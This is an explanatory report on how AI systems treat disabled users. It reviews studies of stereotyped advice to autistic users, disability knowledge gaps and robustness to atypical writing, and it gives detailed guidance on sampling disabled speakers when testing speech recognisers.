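Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how chat assistants respond when the user is the disabled person. They wrote an either-or dilemma for each of 12 common stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted, obsessive or uninterested in romance. In the introversion dilemma, colleagues have invited the user for drinks after a long, draining day, and she must choose whether to decline and rest or go along and get to know the team better.

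Six models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, which gave 120 scenarios per stereotype. The researchers then asked the same six models to choose an option for the user under four conditions:

- she says she is autistic, in one of five wordings
- she says she has the stereotypical trait, for example that she is introverted or shy
- she says she has the opposite trait, for example that she is outgoing
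- she says nothing about herself

Each model answered every scenario ten times under each condition, for a total of about 345,000 answers.

The two trait conditions show whether a dilemma is suitable for the test. If a model gives introverts and extroverts the same advice about drinks, that advice can't show whether it treats autistic people as introverted. Stating the trait or its opposite significantly changed the advice in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model, while disclosing autism changed it in 36.

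The table shows how often each model advised the user to decline the invitation. Each percentage is based on 1,200 answers.

| Model | Nothing disclosed | Introverted | Autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.5% | 56.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.3% | 54.2% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40.2% | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.6% | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 44.2% | 54.8% | 74.6% |
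| DeepSeek V3 | 33.7% | 40.9% | 61.3% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku advised staying away 186 times when the user disclosed nothing and 892 times when she said she was autistic, nearly five times as often. In five of the six models, saying "I am autistic" had a larger effect than saying she was introverted, and in the sixth, Gemini, the effects were equal. This pattern is hard to justify, because being shy or introverted is a direct reason to doubt that she would enjoy the evening, while plenty of autistic people want company.

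When the user called herself extroverted or outgoing, all six models were less likely to advise her to decline than when she disclosed nothing, so they weren't simply reacting to the presence of a self-description.

When users disclosed autism, most models also gave more cautious advice about new experiences, dating and confrontation. DeepSeek V3 recommended a familiar choice, such as a favourite film, in 19.6% of answers without disclosure and 72.6% with it. Llama 4 Scout advised pursuing romance, such as by going on a date, less often after disclosure, falling from 50.8% of answers to 30.7%. The effect on confrontation was smaller. The share of answers in which Claude 3.5 Haiku advised users to confront someone who had upset them fell from 65.2% to 52.1%. Disclosure made little difference in dilemmas about intelligence, honesty or pointing out a colleague's mistake.

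Stereotypes explain only part of this. The researchers used the confrontation dilemmas to test the stereotype that autistic people are dangerous. Llama and DeepSeek recommended confrontation more often to users who called themselves dangerous or threatening than to users who called themselves calm, but less often to autistic users than to users who disclosed nothing. These models were therefore probably not treating autistic users as dangerous. The results fit better with a general tendency to steer autistic users away from stress. The cautious job suggestions for people with schizophrenia are consistent with the same tendency.

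The study has two main weaknesses. The models had to choose A or B, whereas in an ordinary conversation an assistant could suggest going for an hour and then leaving. The prompts also introduced autism artificially, with the words "I have the following attribute", which makes it more conspicuous than a passing mention in a long message. The results are good evidence that the word "autistic" can change a model's advice, but they don't measure how large the change is in real conversations.

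### Why a difference isn't always bias

Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults in the United States. The interviewer is autistic and told the participants so. Each participant saw three charts of the results and three pairs of written answers, with each pair containing one answer with disclosure and one without.

Participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One "really appreciated" it because they didn't want an assistant to push them into something that would lead to burnout. Another said, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." When a model advised against asking someone out, one participant was furious because the advice could have "really negative effects on the person", while another thought it made some sense. Some people found the caution helpful in one example and patronising in another.

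This disagreement makes it hard to say how much an unbiased model's advice would change after a disclosure. Someone who tells an assistant that she is autistic usually wants it to take this into account, so advice that never changed would leave out something she wanted considered. The advice given without disclosure isn't a reliable standard either. Claude 3.5 Haiku told tired users who had not disclosed autism to go out about 85% of the time, which may be too often for anyone.

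A model could give the cautious answer at the right overall rate and still be wrong for many people. Suppose 100 autistic users ask whether to go to the drinks, and 60 of them would be better off at home. A model that told a random 74 to stay at home would wrongly send about 16 people out and keep home about 30 who should have gone. Nearly half would get bad advice, even though the overall rate would look fairly reasonable.

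A more useful test would check whether the model still responds to the user's own circumstances after she discloses autism, for example by adding "I'd like to make friends at work" to the dilemma. If most models still advised her to stay at home, it would be much easier to call the advice biased.

A kindly worded explanation can also make a stereotype in a model's advice harder to notice. One participant assumed from a chart that the model's advice was condescending, but changed their mind after reading an explanation that expressed concern for the user's comfort.

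### Answers about different disabilities

An assistant can also fail disabled people by giving wrong or incomplete information about their disability. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compares models' answers to 234 ordinary questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology with their answers to nine versions of each question, one for each type of disability. One question asks how parents can support children's education at home, and another version asks the same about children with vision impairments. Most of the disability versions are about disabled people in general, so the results show what models know about disability rather than how they treat a user who discloses one.

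The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored the answers automatically in three ways. They used the sentiment tool VADER to score tone, a classifier called Regard to score how favourably the answer portrayed people, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B, to rate qualities such as accuracy, relevance and completeness. For each score, they counted how often the answer about disability was at least 5% worse than the ordinary answer.

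The results varied by disability:

- On overall quality, speech impairments did worst, with 47.6% of answers scoring lower. The best result was 36.2%, for the category that includes autism and ADHD.
- On tone, hearing impairments did worst, at 67.4%.
- On how favourably the answers portrayed people, mobility impairments did worst, at 63.4%.

Each figure is the share of answers that scored lower, so 47.6% for speech impairments doesn't mean those answers were 47.6% worse. If a disability made no difference and the scores varied at random, up to half of the answers would still score lower. GPT-4o's figures of 51% for tone and 49% for quality therefore mean little unless we know how many of its answers scored higher. The evidence is stronger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average scores on questions about visual impairment were significantly worse on all three measures.

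Another problem with the tone score is that VADER tends to give lower scores to clinical terms for disabilities, as the BITS sentences showed. An answer about hearing impairment is likely to repeat such terms, so it could score worse even if its advice was friendly and correct.

The individual errors are more convincing than the averages because anyone who knows the disabilities can see that the answers are wrong. When asked about visual impairment, one model recommended captions and sign language interpreters. Another answer suggested a screen reader for people with hearing impairments, and a third invented a credit card programme for people with mental health conditions. Larger models seemed to make fewer factual mistakes, although the researchers tested few models with more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

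In *Who Gets Left Behind?*, Dash, Bangera and colleagues (2025) looked for omissions instead. They asked 17 models 35 broad questions, such as how workplaces could become more welcoming to disabled people. GPT-4.1 checked which of nine types of disability each answer covered and rated the detail on each from 0 to 3, with 1 for a passing mention, 2 for one concrete example and 3 for several details.

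GPT-4.1's answers had the best coverage, averaging 64% of the nine types, compared with 44% for the worst model. GPT-4.1 covered vision in 91% of its answers and mobility in 89%, but speech in only 26%. It gave several details about vision in 12 of its 35 answers, about speech in one, and about mental health in none.

These results involve a clear conflict of interest because GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, judged the answers and scored highest. A second AI judge agreed with it fairly well, with a score of 0.71 for coverage, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But two language models can make the same mistake about what counts as covering a disability, so the researchers should also have had people check a sample.

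Coverage is also a crude measure of usefulness, since an answer about ramps doesn't need to mention depression. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B covered more types of disability than Qwen2.5-72B, probably because it listed more of them rather than because it knew more about them. The researchers also limited answers to 512 tokens, perhaps 400 English words, which leaves little room for details about nine types. When they gave four models a prompt that named all nine and asked for practical advice on each, coverage rose by only three to five percentage points, possibly in part because of the length limit.

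Both studies nevertheless found that models do poorly on speech impairments. That is a particular concern because many people who can't rely on speech communicate by text, so a text-based assistant ought to suit them well.

### Misspelled and telegraphic messages

A language model receives text as tokens. A common word such as "library" is often a single token, while a misspelling such as "libarary" breaks into several fragments that rarely occur together in the training data. The model must then infer the word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence.

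Chat assistants often interpret misspelled messages correctly, but not always. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, concludes that misspellings reduce the performance of every large language model researchers have tested. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) cites an experiment by Gan and colleagues in which a few typing errors substantially reduced performance on reasoning tasks. Typing errors also lowered diagnostic accuracy in a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues.

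Other results are more encouraging. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was the most robust model in the tests it reviews and handled misspellings almost as well as people do. According to *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* (2025), larger models cope better than small ones, and GPT-4 handles many grammar and punctuation errors. GPT models can generally still interpret a sentence when its word order changes, though Llama models are more sensitive to such changes. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and may well make fewer of these mistakes, but a developer would need to test that.

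In most of these tests, a program or a researcher adds errors to standard text, but disabled people's writing can differ in other ways. Someone with dyslexia may spell a word by its sound or pick a real word that looks similar, such as "defiantly" for "definitely". A deaf person whose first language is a sign language may use that language's word order in English. People who use augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), such as a symbol board or an eye-controlled keyboard, may leave out small words and verb endings because every selection takes effort. Someone with aphasia may leave out the most important word in the sentence.

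Missing words may cause more trouble than misspelled ones because they can leave a message with two meanings. Suppose a woman types "pill morning two forget" with an eye-controlled keyboard. Every word is spelled correctly, so spelling correction wouldn't help. She may have forgotten to take her two morning pills, or she may have taken a second pill because she forgot about the first. An assistant that assumes the first meaning could tell her to take two pills when she has already taken two.

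A model could also interpret a message correctly but misjudge the person who wrote it. If an adult writes in very short sentences because typing is slow, an assistant might answer as if he were a child. The childlike characters in the Special Olympics stories are a good reason to test for this, but they don't show that it happens, because the disability was given in the prompt rather than inferred from anyone's writing.

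To measure either problem, researchers would need real messages from people with dyslexia or aphasia, deaf signers and AAC users. Each writer would explain what they meant and approve a version in standard English, because a researcher who guesses what "pill morning two forget" means could make the same mistake as the model. The researchers would then send both versions to the model several times, because its answers vary even when the message doesn't. They would compare how often the answers to each version were correct and whether the tone differed.

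### What disabled users gain

Many autistic people already use chat assistants and like them. Wohn and colleagues review studies in which autistic users described using them to manage time, finish work tasks, learn skills, handle relationships, talk about their interests and get emotional support. Many valued the advice because they saw the assistant as objective and non-judgmental.

In a 2024 study by Jang and colleagues, autistic workers seeking advice about communication at work preferred a chatbot based on a language model to a person taking part in the experiment. They mentioned its structured replies, earnest tone and convenience. But professionals who reviewed the advice worried that it could be misleading or harmful and that it often assumed a non-autistic point of view. The workers' preference therefore doesn't prove that the advice worked. The chatbot may still benefit someone who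 has nobody else to ask, or who finds asking a colleague stressful.

The 11 people Wohn and colleagues interviewed also saw advantages in disclosing autism. Several preferred the answers given after disclosure because they were more specific and gave clear steps. One participant called the ordinary answers "word vomit". Others thought it condescending to assume that an autistic user needs extra instructions. These impressions come from a few examples the researchers picked, so they don't measure how disclosure affects style.

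Even so, most of the participants said they would tell an assistant that they were autistic when asking for relationship advice, including some who had strongly criticised its answers. Only one said they wouldn't. One participant recommended asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Another suggested describing relevant traits instead of using the word "autistic". The audit partly supports this suggestion, since calling oneself introverted usually changed the advice about invitations less than disclosing autism did. In the dating dilemmas, however, describing a trait could have the larger effect. Gemini's advice hardly changed when users disclosed autism but became much more cautious when they used words such as "unromantic" or "loner".

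There is less evidence here about benefits for people with other disabilities. Special Olympics suggests that AI could simplify medical records, give directions and support decision-making for people with intellectual disabilities. These uses are plausible, but the organization's study of stories didn't test them.

A user who discloses a disability for one question may not be able to keep it from affecting later answers. ChatGPT and Gemini can use earlier conversations to personalise their responses. Someone who mentions autism to get clearer spreadsheet instructions could therefore get more cautious dating advice several weeks later, without knowing why. For this reason, one interviewee preferred to disclose autism in a temporary chat.

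## How should a test sample disability-related variation?

Testers should recruit enough people from each group the system is likely to misread, report each group's results separately, and use people and sentences that are new to the model. This advice rests on standard statistics, but most of the evidence of what goes wrong when testers ignore it comes from speech recognition, and that evidence applies less directly to text, exams and triage.

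Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of words wrong for 98% of its users and 50% wrong for the other 2%. If everyone speaks the same amount, the average word error rate (WER) is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%

which looks much like the 5% that most people get. The average also gives a developer little reason to help the people with the worst results. Halving their error rate, from 50% to 25%, lowers the average by half a point. Cutting everyone else's from 5% to about 4.5% lowers it just as much and is probably easier.

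A random sample of 1,000 users would include only about 20 of the people with the 50% error rate, and small studies may include none. Moharana and colleagues interviewed a manager whose team aimed for 10% of participants to identify as disabled, which meant two people in a study of 20. A product that fails one disabled user in five has a 64% chance of working for both.

Reporting the worst group's error rate alongside the average helps, but with many small groups the worst result is partly bad luck. Zheng and colleagues found that Whisper, with no extra training, had an average per-speaker word error rate of 18% for people with Parkinson's disease, with a standard deviation of 19 points. If a tester had 20 groups of ten speakers with that spread, and every group had the same true error rate, the worst-looking group would still score about 11 points above it. Before announcing that a system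 fails a particular group, the tester should recruit more people from that group and check whether the result holds.

### Diagnosis, feature or severity

Recruiting by diagnosis is easiest, because charities and clinics are organised around it, but diagnosis is a poor guide to how a person sounds. A standard deviation of 19 points among people with Parkinson's disease means that some get nearly perfect transcripts and others get mostly errors. *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian collection of recordings from 102 people with ALS, 21 of whom had no measurable speech impairment. If a tester counted those 21 as typical of ALS, the recogniser would look better than it is for people whose speech ALS has changed. Diagnosis is the right basis for recruiting when the name of the condition causes the misreading, as when a language model reads "autism" on a CV.

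Functional features, such as pause length, speech clarity, tremor or spelling, are closer than diagnoses to what the system detects. A voice assistant's endpointer responds the same way to two seconds of silence whether a speaker with aphasia is looking for a word or a speaker who stutters is blocked on a sound. Sampling by pause length would cover both speakers, as well as people with no diagnosis. But sampling by features would miss any that the tester hadn't thought to measure. A tester who sampled wheelchair users by speed and height could easily leave out a woman who travels backwards. Features of a recording also can't show that a deaf applicant left a question unanswered because it had no captions.

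Severity bands show how quickly errors rise as speech becomes harder to understand, but collections define the bands differently. CANDOR brings together 61 collections of speech, of which 46 have no severity labels. The other 15 use five kinds of clinical scale, plus labels produced by models. One scale measures how well listeners understand the speaker, another is a patient self-rating, and a third measures voice quality. Muller and colleagues conclude that there is no valid way to convert one scale into another, so a "moderate" rating in one study may not match the same rating in another.

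Nguyen and colleagues grouped speakers by Whisper's errors instead of using clinical scales. They measured the improvement on a different recogniser because testing Whisper on speakers chosen for its errors would make it look unusually bad. This method takes little work and can be used on any recordings with transcripts. However, it can put a person with a severe stutter in the same group as a person with severe dysarthria, although a recogniser may need different fixes for each condition.

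A sensible compromise is to recruit by diagnosis, measure each person's features and severity, and report results by severity within each broad type of speech.

Speech can also change within a day. Suppose a speech recognizer's word error rate for a man with Parkinson's disease is 8% an hour after he takes his medication and 30% just before his next dose. A tester who records him only after his morning dose will report 8%. Recording everyone twice, once when they expect to speak well and once when they are tired or due for medication, would show how large such changes are. The same applies to typing with a tremor.

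Combinations of disabilities are harder to sample. Ten conditions make 45 possible pairs, and recruiting 60 people for each pair would take 2,700 people. *Centering the Margins* (2023) offers an alternative for testing toxicity classifiers. It uses outlier detection, rather than comparisons between named groups, to find text about people whose combination of characteristics is far from the norm. The classifiers' squared errors were up to 70.4% worse for these outliers. Someone testing speech recognition could similarly start by checking transcripts from the speakers whose pace, pauses and clarity differ most from everyone else's. An outlier isn't necessarily disabled or badly served, so this method can help find problems but can't replace deliberate recruitment.

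### How many people and how many recordings

Ten recordings from one person contain less information than one recording from each of ten people, because a recogniser that fails on someone's first sentence will probably fail on the second. Statisticians describe this with the within-speaker correlation, ρ. It is 0 if a person's results are no more alike than strangers' results, and 1 if everything a person says gets the same result. With m recordings from each speaker and N recordings in all,

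design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = N / design effect

The effective sample size is the number of independent recordings that would be equally informative. The table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

| Speakers | Recordings from each | Total recordings | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 300.7 | 33 |
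| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 270 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

With ten speakers, 9,000 more recordings add almost nothing, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of speakers divided by ρ, which is 33 here. The ρ of 0.3 is only an example, and a tester should estimate the real value from a small pilot.

In CANDOR, Muller and colleagues tested a Mandarin speech recogniser on 7,492 real recordings and found that it got 33.73% of characters wrong. The recordings came from only seven people, one of whom supplied 5,443 of them. To see how much the result depended on those seven, they drew seven speakers at random from the group 2,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the error rate each time. The middle 95% of the error rates ran from about 17% to 60%. A company could describe this as a test on thousands of recordings and still not know whether the recogniser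 gets about one character in six wrong or more than half.

The number of speakers needed depends on how much they differ:

speakers needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin of error)²

A tester would need about 57 speakers to estimate Whisper's average WER for people with Parkinson's disease to within five points. For people with ALS, Zheng and colleagues found a standard deviation of only about 10 points, so about 16 speakers would be enough. Both sample sizes are approximations, and they are less reliable when a few speakers have extremely high error rates.

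Ruling out rare failures takes more people than most testers expect. If a device fails on 1% of commands, its chance of passing n independent trials in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about 300 trials. A tester therefore needs about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%, or about 475 trials if one fails. If each person gives ten commands, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, matching 300 independent trials takes roughly 1,110 commands from 111 people. Even then, the failure rate is an average, and it can be as low as 0.5% for a device that always fails for one person in 200.

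Small panels also tend to make systems look better than they are. Nguyen and colleagues used a panel of 41 speakers to choose between versions of their recogniser. Many apparent improvements were smaller than the uncertainty from having so few people, and these rarely held up on other speakers. Several changes that made no difference overall made results worse for people who spoke slowly or had severe impairments. On the hidden test of the second Speech Accessibility Project challenge (SAPC2), the error rate of one of their best entries was 1.29 times its rate on the panel. The panel's different mix of conditions seems to explain about 40% of that gap.

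### Four collections of atypical speech

Two small collections dominated research on dysarthric speech for years, and the two large ones are more recent.

| Collection | Speakers with atypical speech | Conditions | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| UASpeech | 15 | Cerebral palsy | English |
| TORGO | 8 | Cerebral palsy, ALS | English |
| Project Euphonia (Google) | About 3,000 | Various, including dysarthria | Five |
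| Speech Accessibility Project | 1,236 in the release used for CANDOR | Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy, Down syndrome, stroke | English |

UASpeech contains only isolated words, so testers can't use it to check how a recogniser handles sentences. *Fine-Tuning Automatic Speech Recognition for People with Parkinson's* (2024) notes that the Speech Accessibility Project, unlike UASpeech and TORGO, was designed for testing recognisers on speakers they weren't trained on. Outside testers can't use Euphonia's recordings because Google has never released them. Only 132 of Euphonia's speakers recorded in a language other than English.

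The Speech Accessibility Project is the best choice for most tests in English. People with Parkinson's disease used to dominate its sample but now make up about a third of it. However, only 188 of the 1,236 speakers have severity ratings. The University of Illinois recruited them with the help of patient advocacy organisations, which are good at reaching people who have a diagnosis and are in touch with others who share it, but probably miss people who have neither. *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in LowResource Languages* (2025) describes recruiting Akan speakers in Ghana through speech and language therapists, which favours people who can get therapy. The Ghanaian team also added spoken versions of the prompts to include people who can't read Akan.

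Little test data exists for languages other than English. CANDOR includes 2,057 speakers classified as dysarthric, but without the Speech Accessibility Project it has only 821, across 15 languages. Luganda has seven speakers and French has three. All but one of the 695 people with Parkinson's disease speak a European language. CANDOR also leaves out 29 people with hearing impairments from a Dutch collection because their speech isn't dysarthric. That collection could be a starting point for testing speech recognisers on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers.

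A good sample can still lose its most important members during the analysis. A data scientist told Moharana and colleagues that part of a speech dataset was unintelligible, and that a coworker thought it probably came from people with speech disabilities. The data scientist left it out. Xu and colleagues excluded 128 of 245 recordings from FluencyBank, an archive of stuttered speech, because they were conversations between children and adults with short or fragmented utterances. That may have been reasonable for their purpose, but their results provide little evidence about children who stutter.

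Software can also drop speakers from a test without anyone deciding to. Muller and colleagues found that their test program had skipped the real dysarthric recordings in eight languages because it couldn't open the files, and had calculated scores from what remained. Testers should publish how many speakers and recordings entered the test, how many counted toward the final score, and why the rest didn't. They should also count blank transcripts as failures rather than exclude them.

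### New speakers and new sentences

A recogniser trained on a person's voice or on the exact words of the test will score better than it would for a new customer. Nguyen and colleagues measured both effects by leaving some recordings out of their training data. The table shows the character error rate (CER) of their fine-tuned recogniser, with its rate before fine-tuning in brackets.

| | Sentence in the training data | New sentence |
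|---|---|---|
| Speaker in the training data | 1.45% (13.87%) | 5.02% (9.32%) |
| New speaker | 2.58% (16.18%) | 6.42% (9.89%) |

Familiar sentences made more difference than familiar voices. For a new speaker, the character error rate (CER) was 3.8 points lower on sentences from the training data than on new ones, while for a new sentence it was only 1.4 points lower if the speaker was familiar. The familiar sentences weren't easier to begin with, as the recogniser did worse on them before fine-tuning (figures in brackets). Differences in recording length explain only part of the gap.

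Testing on sentences used in training understates the error rate most, in absolute terms, for the people who are hardest to understand. Among speakers for whom Whisper had a character error rate (CER) of at least 30%, the fine-tuned recogniser had a CER of 16% across all recordings, most of which used familiar sentences, and 31% on new sentences alone. A company that reused its training prompts in the test would therefore report about half the true error rate for this group.

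Wording from the test set can easily appear in the training data because collections give many people the same prompts. In the 2025 challenge, this was true of about 59% of the recordings in the first test set, and Zheng and colleagues removed them before scoring. Test speakers can also end up in the training data, since two collections may give the same person different labels or different people the same label. Muller and colleagues now run an automatic check for overlap before any training, after it found dozens of speakers in both the training and test data.

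### Can simulated disability stand in for real people?

Simulation takes few resources and gives testers complete control, but whether it predicts real errors depends on what they simulate. A paired test that adds "autism" to a CV is barely a simulation, because a real applicant would write the same word. Inserted typing errors are a rougher imitation, and the studies of medical advice and chat assistants didn't compare the inserted errors with those made by people who have a tremor or dyslexia. Synthetic speech has to imitate much more, and researchers have compared it with real speech.

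*Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six recognisers on 1,373 utterances by people who stutter and on 308 audiobook recordings to which a program had added repetitions, pauses, stretched sounds and words such as "um". The stuttered utterances were compared with a computer voice reading their transcripts without the disfluencies, and the altered audiobooks with the originals. The table gives the WER on disfluent speech and how many percentage points higher it was than on the fluent version. The figures are from March 2024, and several of these services have changed since.

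| Recogniser | Real stuttering: WER | Real: increase | Synthetic: WER | Synthetic: increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 12.1% | 5.8 | 19.8% | 16.7 |
| Microsoft Azure | 16.8% | 9.5 | 22.8% | 19.1 |
| Rev.AI | 26.3% | 10.4 | 25.4% | 19.2 |
| Google Cloud | 27.5% | 20.6 | 26.8% | 19.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 38.0% | 27.9 | 25.9% | 22.6 |
| IBM Watson | 47.6% | 30.9 | 56.0% | 36.9 |

The six recognisers rank in the same order by increase on real and synthetic stuttering, which is evidence in favour of simulation, though not strong evidence with so few systems. The sizes of the increases are much less reliable. Whisper's increase was nearly three times as large on synthetic stutters as on real ones. The increases for Azure, Rev.AI and Google were within a point of each other on synthetic stutters, but on real stuttering Google's was about twice as large as the other two. The synthetic stutters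 also made wav2vec 2.0 look better than it did on real stuttering, possibly because it had trained on audiobooks from the same library.

Simulation can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Among Mujtaba and colleagues' synthetic recordings, those with stretched sounds had the highest average WER of any type, at 47%. Yet Lea and colleagues, using Apple's recogniser, found no significant link between errors and prolonged sounds in the speech of people who stutter. Mujtaba and colleagues stretched each chosen sound to between five and 25 times its length, which may be more than most people do. They advise against using their synthetic recordings alone to study bias.

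For dysarthria, results on real and synthetic speech can differ greatly. The Mandarin recogniser that got 33.73% of characters wrong on real speech got only 4.72% wrong on synthetic speech. This is partly because it had trained on output from the same synthesis program, and the synthetic voices came from people without dysarthria. Further training that added this synthetic speech lowered its error rate by 3.28 points on synthetic recordings but produced no detectable change on real ones. A team that tested only on synthetic speech would have measured an improvement that its users might never notice.

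Synthetic speech is more promising as training material. In *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026), Whisper models trained only on synthetic dysarthric speech did nearly as well as models trained on real recordings. This is consistent with the case against synthetic tests, because synthetic speech can move a model in the right direction without being accurate enough to measure the size of its errors.

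Sounding realistic isn't enough to make synthetic speech a good test sample either. In *Voice Cloning for Dysarthric Speech Synthesis* (2025), a speech-language pathologist mistook 30% of the synthetic samples for real ones. In *Stutter-Solver* (2024), 11 listeners rated the naturalness of three sets of simulated disfluencies at about three out of five. Neither result shows whether a recogniser would make the same mistakes on synthetic speech as on real speech.

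Some designers now ask a language model to play a disabled user and comment on a product. *NeuroDivSim* (2026), which describes a design tool for thinking about cognitive differences, warns that such simulated users can repeat stereotypes and replace research with people. It also cites evidence that imitating a disability can lower designers' opinion of disabled people's abilities. Language models tend to portray people with intellectual disabilities as childlike, so a simulated user with an intellectual disability would be a poor guide to what real users need.

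Simulation is most useful between tests with real people. A developer can run thousands of synthetic recordings overnight to check whether an update has broken something, then test with real speakers again before claiming that the system works for them.

### Consent, payment and privacy

Testing with real people takes their time and involves sensitive information. *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a collection of Akan speech in which participants accepted a consent form in the recording app. The form covered the purpose of the project, how the researchers would use the recordings, how much participants would be paid and their right to withdraw at any time. A tester should offer the same information aloud or in plain language to anyone who needs it.

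Participants can consent to fewer uses of their recordings than the licence allows. Muller and colleagues mention an openly licensed Akan collection whose participants agreed only to training a speech recogniser. A company that checked only the licence might use the recordings for something the speakers never agreed to, such as testing hiring software. Muller and colleagues also say it is unsettled whether approval for an original study covers adding its recordings to a larger collection.

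Payment affects both fairness and who takes part. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a voluntary national standard from Accessibility Standards Canada, calls for paying disabled people fairly when they test a system. Someone with severe dysarthria may need an hour to record what another person records in ten minutes, so paying per sentence would give the lowest hourly wage to the people whose recordings are most valuable.

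Removing names doesn't always protect participants. Muller and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,800 people with speech or voice disorders that found people with dysarthria were about as identifiable by voice as people without a disorder. Participants in small groups are at greater risk. If a paper names the country, condition, hospital, study and date for a collection with one participant, anyone who can see the hospital's patient list may be able to identify that person. The researchers tried matching recordings from three such people against about 2,300 speakers. For two of them, at most 14% of the software's matches were correct, but for the third, 82% were.

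The detailed results that reveal misreadings also make participants easier to identify. The Speech Accessibility Project withholds most of what participants say about themselves, including their gender. This protects their privacy, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether a speech recogniser works worse for women with Parkinson's disease than for men with it. As a compromise, the organisation that holds the data could run such comparisons itself and publish results only for groups above a minimum size.

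Small communities can also tire of being studied. A researcher told Moharana and colleagues that one reason for rarely including disabled people was to avoid overburdening them. The concern is fair, but disabled people who are left out of testing find the faults after the product is on sale, without being paid. The same researcher described a study with users of assistive technology that the team dropped because approval took so long. Sharing recordings between companies, where consent allows, would reduce the burden on disabled people more than excluding them does. So would asking each person for fewer recordings, which loses very little information, as the design effect shows.

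### Treviranus's argument about the margins

Treviranus argues that better sampling can't solve the main problem. She imagines everyone's needs as dots on a chart. About 80% cluster in the middle, and the rest are scattered around them, further apart the further they are from the centre. Disabled people's needs are often among the scattered dots. Because disabled people share only their distance from the average, dividing them into groups leaves many out. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference* (2024), Treviranus writes that even with full proportional representation, "the machine will still side with the statistically average". She adds that in risk assessments, harm to disabled people will be dismissed as anecdotal when weighed against benefits to the majority.

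Treviranus is right about proportional samples. If 2% of speakers have a certain kind of speech, a proportional training set has 49 times as many examples from everyone else, so training favors getting everyone else right. But neither training nor testing has to be proportional. A tester can recruit 500 people from the 2% and 500 from the rest, report both error rates, and then calculate the overall rate by weighting the groups at 2% and 98%. Treviranus has tried something similar in training. Her "lawnmower of justice" removes some of the examples near the average so that the model has to take more account of those far from it, though she describes it as a very early model and gives no error rates.

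Her claim that statistical conclusions hold only for the average is too strong, because a recogniser's output depends on the voice it receives. If the training data include enough people with severe dysarthria, the recogniser can learn what their consonants sound like without getting worse at typical speech. Nguyen and colleagues' results support this, since fine-tuning on atypical speech removed the largest share of errors for the people who were hardest to understand. If more data always favoured average speakers, those people should have benefited least.

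But the hardest group still had 31% of characters wrong afterwards, which illustrates Treviranus's point. Oversampling also helps only groups that someone has thought to recruit, and it can't help a person whose way of speaking or moving is nearly unique. The Canadian standard, whose committee she chaired, protects such people by requiring organisations to get disabled people's informed consent to AI-assisted decisions and offer them an equivalent alternative. Under the standard, a lack of numbers is also no reason to delay preventing serious harm. That seems right. If an exam system flags the only student in a university with a rare eye condition, the university doesn't need a statistically significant result before giving her another way to take the exam.

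### A sampling plan for one voice assistant

Suppose a company wants to test an English-language voice assistant for the home. It should recruit through speech therapists, stuttering associations, stroke and deaf organisations, and an open invitation to anyone who has given up on voice assistants. It shouldn't start with its own usage logs, because most people the assistant fails to understand have stopped using it.

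It could aim for 60 people in each of nine groups, or 540 in all:

- mild, moderate and severe dysarthria
- mild, moderate and severe stuttering
- aphasia
- deaf speakers
- typical speakers, for comparison

The same listeners should rate every speaker's severity, using one scale for dysarthria and another for stuttering. No single condition should account for more than a third of any dysarthria group, or Parkinson's disease could dominate again. If the budget covers only 300 people, the company should merge the mild groups with the moderate ones and keep the severe groups at full size, because their results are likely to be the worst and most varied.

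Each participant gives 20 commands to a working device at home, ten at a time of day when they expect to speak well and ten when they expect to speak badly. With a working device, the test also counts commands that the assistant cuts off. Half of the commands come from a list the company has never used in training, and participants make up the rest. Participants can have someone else set up the equipment, and everyone is paid by the hour, including anyone who stops early.

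With a correlation of 0.3, 20 commands from each of 60 people have a design effect of 6.7 and an effective sample size of about 179. If the assistant fails on 20% of a group's commands, the margin of error is about six points. Asking each person for 40 commands would raise the effective sample size only to 189, which wouldn't be worth the extra effort for people who find speaking tiring. To rule out a 1% failure rate in a group, the company would need about 100 people and no failures.

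The company should also keep about 40 places for people who belong to several groups, such as a deaf woman who has had a stroke, or to none. Forty people this different can't provide a meaningful error rate, so someone should go through each person's results with them, fix what can be fixed, and make sure they can control the device by text or a button when speech fails.

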